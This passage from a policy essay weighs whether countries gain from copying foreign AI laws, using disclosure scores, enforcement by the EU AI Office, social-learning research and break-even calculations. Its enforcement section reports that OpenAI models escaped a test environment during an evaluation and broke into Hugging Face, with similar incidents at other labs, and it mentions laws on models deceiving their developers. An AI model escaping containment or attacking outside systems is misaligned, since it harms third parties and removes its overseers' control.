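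The scores measure what companies disclosed, not necessarily what they did. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored 0% for protecting their models from theft, and the average was 17%, but a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies scored 100% for marking AI-generated sound and images, some of them because they make no models that produce either. There is also no baseline from before 2023, so nobody can tell how much of this conduct the promises caused.

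Eight companies appear in both studies, which makes it possible to set their promises beside their disclosed conduct.

| Company | Disclosed conduct on White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Content of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
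| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different standards, so only the companies' rankings are worth comparing, and these are similar. Companies with fuller frameworks also disclosed more of the conduct they had promised. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the best frameworks are a facade, because a company that tends to publish more will do well in both columns.

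Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on their safety work as a whole, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Outside compliance reviews

Readers cannot tell from public documents whether a company is doing more or less than it has promised. A reviewer who can question staff and read internal test results has a much better chance of finding out. Two of the twelve companies firmly promised such reviews in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. G42 promised yearly outside audits of compliance with its framework, and Anthropic promised a review about once a year.

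Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether the company followed its policy, for example by running tests on time and sending the results to the right people, but would not judge whether the tests could detect a dangerous model or whether the policy reduces risk.

Reviews are also less useful when the commitments they check are vague. If 25 of a framework's 40 commitments said that the company "may" do something, an auditor could test only the other 15, and a company that kept those would pass. Illinois's audits will reveal more about developers with specific frameworks than about those with vague ones, which gives companies another reason to be vague unless regulators insist on detail.

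Companies have legitimate worries about letting outsiders see how they protect their models, and few people are qualified to audit them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also showed that auditors easily become less honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Still, even a narrow review would have revealed that the report on Grok 4 was missing.

### The first enforcement

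Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

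The AI Office used its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Asking for documents is an early step, but a regulator that wanted the rules only for show would not have needed to take it within three weeks.

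The EU's AI Act had already faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Google later reported similar incidents. In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the act applies. Its duties apply to models on the European market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on any market yet.

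*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. These would be the first cases under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wiener thinks choosing a narrower law over SB 1047 was a mistake. States that closely copied California's definition of a reportable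 incident would have copied this gap too.

Much of SB 53's implementation was still undecided ten months after it took effect. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, discusses which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Its contributors' later jobs are a small clue about the state's capacity. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, while another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

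## When a copied rule is better than none

The argument's fourth premise is that a hollow rule is worse than what the adopter would otherwise have had, so testing it means working out what the alternative would have been. A parliament that rejects a copy of the EU AI Act may pass nothing for ten years, write its own law, or pass much the same copy three years later. Defenders of copying usually compare the copy with no rule, while critics often compare it with a law the country writes itself.

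Most countries without an AI law still have laws on discrimination, product safety or privacy that cover some uses of AI, so a copied AI law is better than none only if it improves on those.

### What copying offers

A legislature that starts from a foreign text gets definitions, exceptions and compromises that took others years to work out. A country that copies the EU's wording can also use the European standards bodies' technical standards, once they are finished, and court rulings that interpret the duties in the EU's law. This helps small states most, since a ministry with three lawyers cannot write its own method for testing medical software.

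Shared rules may also let companies meet one standard in many countries. Crum doubts this will matter as much for AI as it did for privacy, because buyers can easily swap one AI model for another and providers can easily tailor their products to each country. But a company that sells many versions of a product would still rather write one set of safety documents for all of them.

A copied law can also be useful years later. Kenya's High Court relied on the privacy law to stop the digital identity card. Without that law, the judges would have needed another legal ground.

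### A tournament of copiers

Research on social learning gives a more general reason to expect copying to help. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a computer tournament to find the best strategy for learning in a changing world. Simulated individuals had 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs could change at any time. In each round, an individual could try an unfamiliar behaviour to learn its payoff, watch others, or collect the payoff from a behaviour it already knew. Individuals with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which normally inherited their strategy.

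The best two of the 104 strategies learned almost entirely by copying, whereas most earlier theory had predicted that a mixture of trial and copying would win. They did so even though copying was prone to error and, in the first stage, taught the copier nothing new 53% of the time. Heavy copiers stayed ahead across a wide range of error rates and speeds of change. When the organisers rewrote the winning strategy so that it could learn only by trial, it came last among the ten finalists.

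Copying worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so a copier mostly saw behaviours that someone had preferred to an alternative. With this filtering, copying did well even when the copier learned nothing about payoffs, but it did poorly in simulations that removed the filtering. By analogy, a government that ignores results can still end up with a good rule, as long as the country it copies has tried several and kept the best.

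AI rules meet that condition only in part. The EU compared options on paper before passing its act, but it has not yet applied the high-risk duties, so it has not been able to drop versions that worked badly. Each behaviour in the tournament also had the same payoff for everyone, whereas a rule that works in Germany may fail in a country with no one to carry out the assessments. The simulated individuals could not recognise one another, so the tournament did not test copying based on prestige.

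Among the tournament's finalists, strategies that did better in competition tended to earn lower average payoffs when everyone in a population used them. Copiers relied on others to discover new behaviours. In a population of pure copiers, new behaviours appeared only through copying errors, and payoffs fell when the organisers removed those errors.

If forty countries copy the EU's high-risk duties and none measures the results, they will know no more about how well the duties work than one country would, much as in an informational cascade. Changes to the original, such as Vietnam's official list of high-risk systems or Illinois's compulsory audits, help other governments too, by letting them compare versions.

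Crum sees the AI Act as an open-ended experiment. It contains two rival approaches: national supervision of most high-risk systems and central supervision of general-purpose models. Controlling the models well might remove many of the risks in products built on them, or controlling the products might force developers to change the models. Crum thinks one approach may come to dominate and some provisions may remain "a dead letter". A country that copies the whole act today cannot know which parts the EU will end up relying on. It could more safely copy the bans, which are among the act's few concrete rules, and wait to see how the rest turns out.

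### How copying can do harm

An unenforced rule can make people less careful than they would be with no rule. Suppose a hospital skips its own trial of a diagnostic system because the law requires such systems to pass an assessment. If nobody checked the assessment, patients may be worse off than if the law had never existed. Crum argues that AI companies have an interest in regulation because it leads people to trust their products in a way the companies cannot achieve on their own. That trust makes a working rule valuable, but it is dangerous if the rule is not enforced. The danger is smaller in countries where people assume that most laws go unenforced.

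Passing a law can also use up the political attention that a better one would need. *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) describes what tends to happen after a country with weak administration adopts an ambitious "best practice" law. Companies find it easier to get an exemption than to lobby for better rules. Campaigners who fought for the law refuse to see it relaxed, and politicians like choosing whom to enforce it against. This does not always happen; New York City's hiring law attracted a critical audit, and the agency responsible now has more money and staff.

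A copied law can burden the wrong companies, because it may reach local businesses but not foreign developers. Critics fear this will happen to companies that deploy AI in Colombia.

Copying an untested rule early can lock in its mistakes. The EU changed its own AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. According to the preamble to the amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original definition of a "safety component" risked putting too many systems in the high-risk tier, and the duty to ensure that staff understood AI did not suit every organisation. The amendment narrowed the definition and softened the duty. A country that copied the 2024 text still has the versions the EU abandoned, and must pass its own amendment to replace them.

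The best-documented danger is premature load bearing, the problem that Mozambique's finance officials had with their new system. An agency that takes on too much too early may lose what ability it had, and repeated failure makes people doubt that reform is possible. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) compares this to getting a steel cable across a chasm. One can shoot a thread across with an arrow, then use the thread to pull a string, the string to pull a rope, and the rope to pull the cable. Anyone who sends a heavy load across when only the string is in place loses both the load and the string.

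In one of the book's examples, Indian states set up independent electricity regulators using legislation copied from abroad. The regulators were supposed to resist political pressure and raise prices enough to cover costs. They did not, because the states lacked the professional norms, political history and experienced organisations that had made the model work elsewhere.

The book compares how long a construction permit should take by law with how long firms in 63 countries said it took. Firms reported an average of 58 days where the legal procedure took less than 200 days, and 47 days where it took more than 300. Pritchett recounts that in Sudan in 2014, the legal procedure took 270 days, but 101 of 108 firms told surveyors they had received their permits in under 15 days. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2022) found that stricter rules went with less compliance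 in countries with low state capability.

This is an association, and the cause could run the other way, since officials who sell exemptions have a reason to want strict rules. But a broader law could still reduce compliance. Suppose an AI regulator can inspect 40 systems a year, the fine for a breach is $100,000, and compliance costs $20,000 per system each year. If the law covers 40 systems, every company expects an inspection, and complying is cheaper than paying the fine. If it covers 400, the chance of an inspection is one in ten and the expected fine is only $10,000. Companies that care only about money will ignore the law, including the 40 that would have obeyed a narrower one.

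### The break-even chance

A simple calculation shows how likely a rule must be to be applied before copying it makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copied rule brings a benefit of 10 if the authorities apply it, does harm of 2 through false assurance if they do not, and costs 1 to adopt in either case. If *p* is the chance that they apply it, the expected gain over having no rule is:

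10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 1 = 12*p* − 3

Copying is better than having no rule if *p* is above 25%. A country that ends up not applying the rule it copied is 3 worse off than with no rule, so the fourth premise holds in this example. But if that country had a 40% chance of applying the rule, it was still right to copy it.

The 25% threshold applies to the chance that someone applies the rule and that it works. Suppose an untested rule has a 50% chance of working, and a rule that doesn't work creates the same false assurance as one nobody applies. A country should then copy the rule only if the chance that someone will apply it is above 50% (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

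The possibility of later use lowers the threshold. The dormant law in the earlier example had about a 40% chance of revival within ten years. If revival brings half the full benefit, or 5, that chance is worth 2 (0.4 × 5), which cancels the harm from false assurance. The threshold then falls to 10%.

Ignoring revival, the general threshold is (harm + cost) ÷ (benefit + harm). Higher stakes alone, even catastrophic ones, lower it slightly because the cost of adoption matters less. The threshold rises when the harm from false assurance grows relative to the benefit.

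| Case | Benefit if applied | Harm if not | Cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Stakes ten times higher | 100 | 20 | 1 | 17.5% |
| False assurance fifteen times costlier | 10 | 30 | 1 | 77.5% |
| Both stakes and false assurance higher | 100 | 300 | 1 | 75% |

False assurance can do more harm than the rule could do good if it leads people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, and a properly applied safety framework would cut its chance by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit of 10 units. A government that would have kept a powerful model away from its electricity grid now allows it in because the developer has a framework on file. If nobody applies the framework and the model adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is 30 units. Copying then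 makes sense only if the government is at least 77.5% sure it will apply the rule. The threshold is much lower for something people would do anyway, such as using chatbots.

Comparing the copy with other laws can change the answer again. The table below covers the next ten years and rests on three assumptions: officials are more likely to apply a rule they designed for their own courts and agencies, such a rule costs more to write, and delaying a rule by three years removes 30% of its benefits and harms.

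| Option | Chance of application | Cost | Expected gain over no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy now | 40% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Local rule now | 60% | 3 | 2.2 |
| Local rule in three years | 60% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Copy in three years, after hiring inspectors | 70% | 2 | 2.5 |

In this example, a local rule is better than a copy if it is ready now but worse if it takes three years to write. Waiting can still be better if the government uses the time to build an agency. Otherwise, copying at once is better.

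### Remedies for particular problems

Phasing in duties helps when an agency has too much to do. A country could begin by requiring developers to register high-risk systems, then require assessments for one sector, such as health care, and add others as the regulator gains experience. Deciding what should trigger each stage is harder. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted the EU's high-risk duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with final dates in case those tools were late. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

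Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they can arrive before anyone is ready. A readiness test avoids that problem but rewards delay, and the companies that help write technical standards may be in no hurry to finish them. A country that copies a rule could combine the two by starting the duties when its regulator has a set number of trained staff or on a final date, whichever comes first.

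Review clauses help keep mistakes from getting locked in. The EU act requires regular review of its list of banned practices, and the 2026 amendment added the ban on AI systems that generate sexual abuse material. But a review doesn't guarantee learning. Niestadt reports that the Commission proposed the amendment without a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, which some critics disputed. A clause that makes a duty expire unless parliament renews it puts more pressure on legislators to look at results, but it also gives opponents a chance to end a rule that works.

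If expertise is scarce, several countries could share a regulator. Ten small states that could each afford four specialists could together employ forty, enough to have some who understand medical software and others who understand cyberattacks. The EU already does something similar for general-purpose models through the AI Office. But each state would have to give a foreign-based office real power over its own companies. People with complaints would still need someone nearby who speaks their language and knows the local courts.

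Relying on another country's evaluations could help with foreign developers, who may refuse to repeat their tests for a small market. How well this works depends on what the test measures. If a foreign institute finds that a model can break into well-defended computers, the finding holds wherever people use the same model. A finding that hiring software treats men and women equally in Germany is much weaker evidence of how it treats applicants in Colombia, so Colombia would still need local tests. The borrowing country also has to trust that the evaluator was honest and that the developer sells it the same version.

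These measures will help little if the regulator has no money. Funding inspectors before the duties begin raises the chance that someone will apply the rule, and it is also a sign of whether the government intends to enforce it. A finance ministry that refuses to fund ten posts while the bill is in parliament is unlikely to fund them after ministers have taken credit for passing it.
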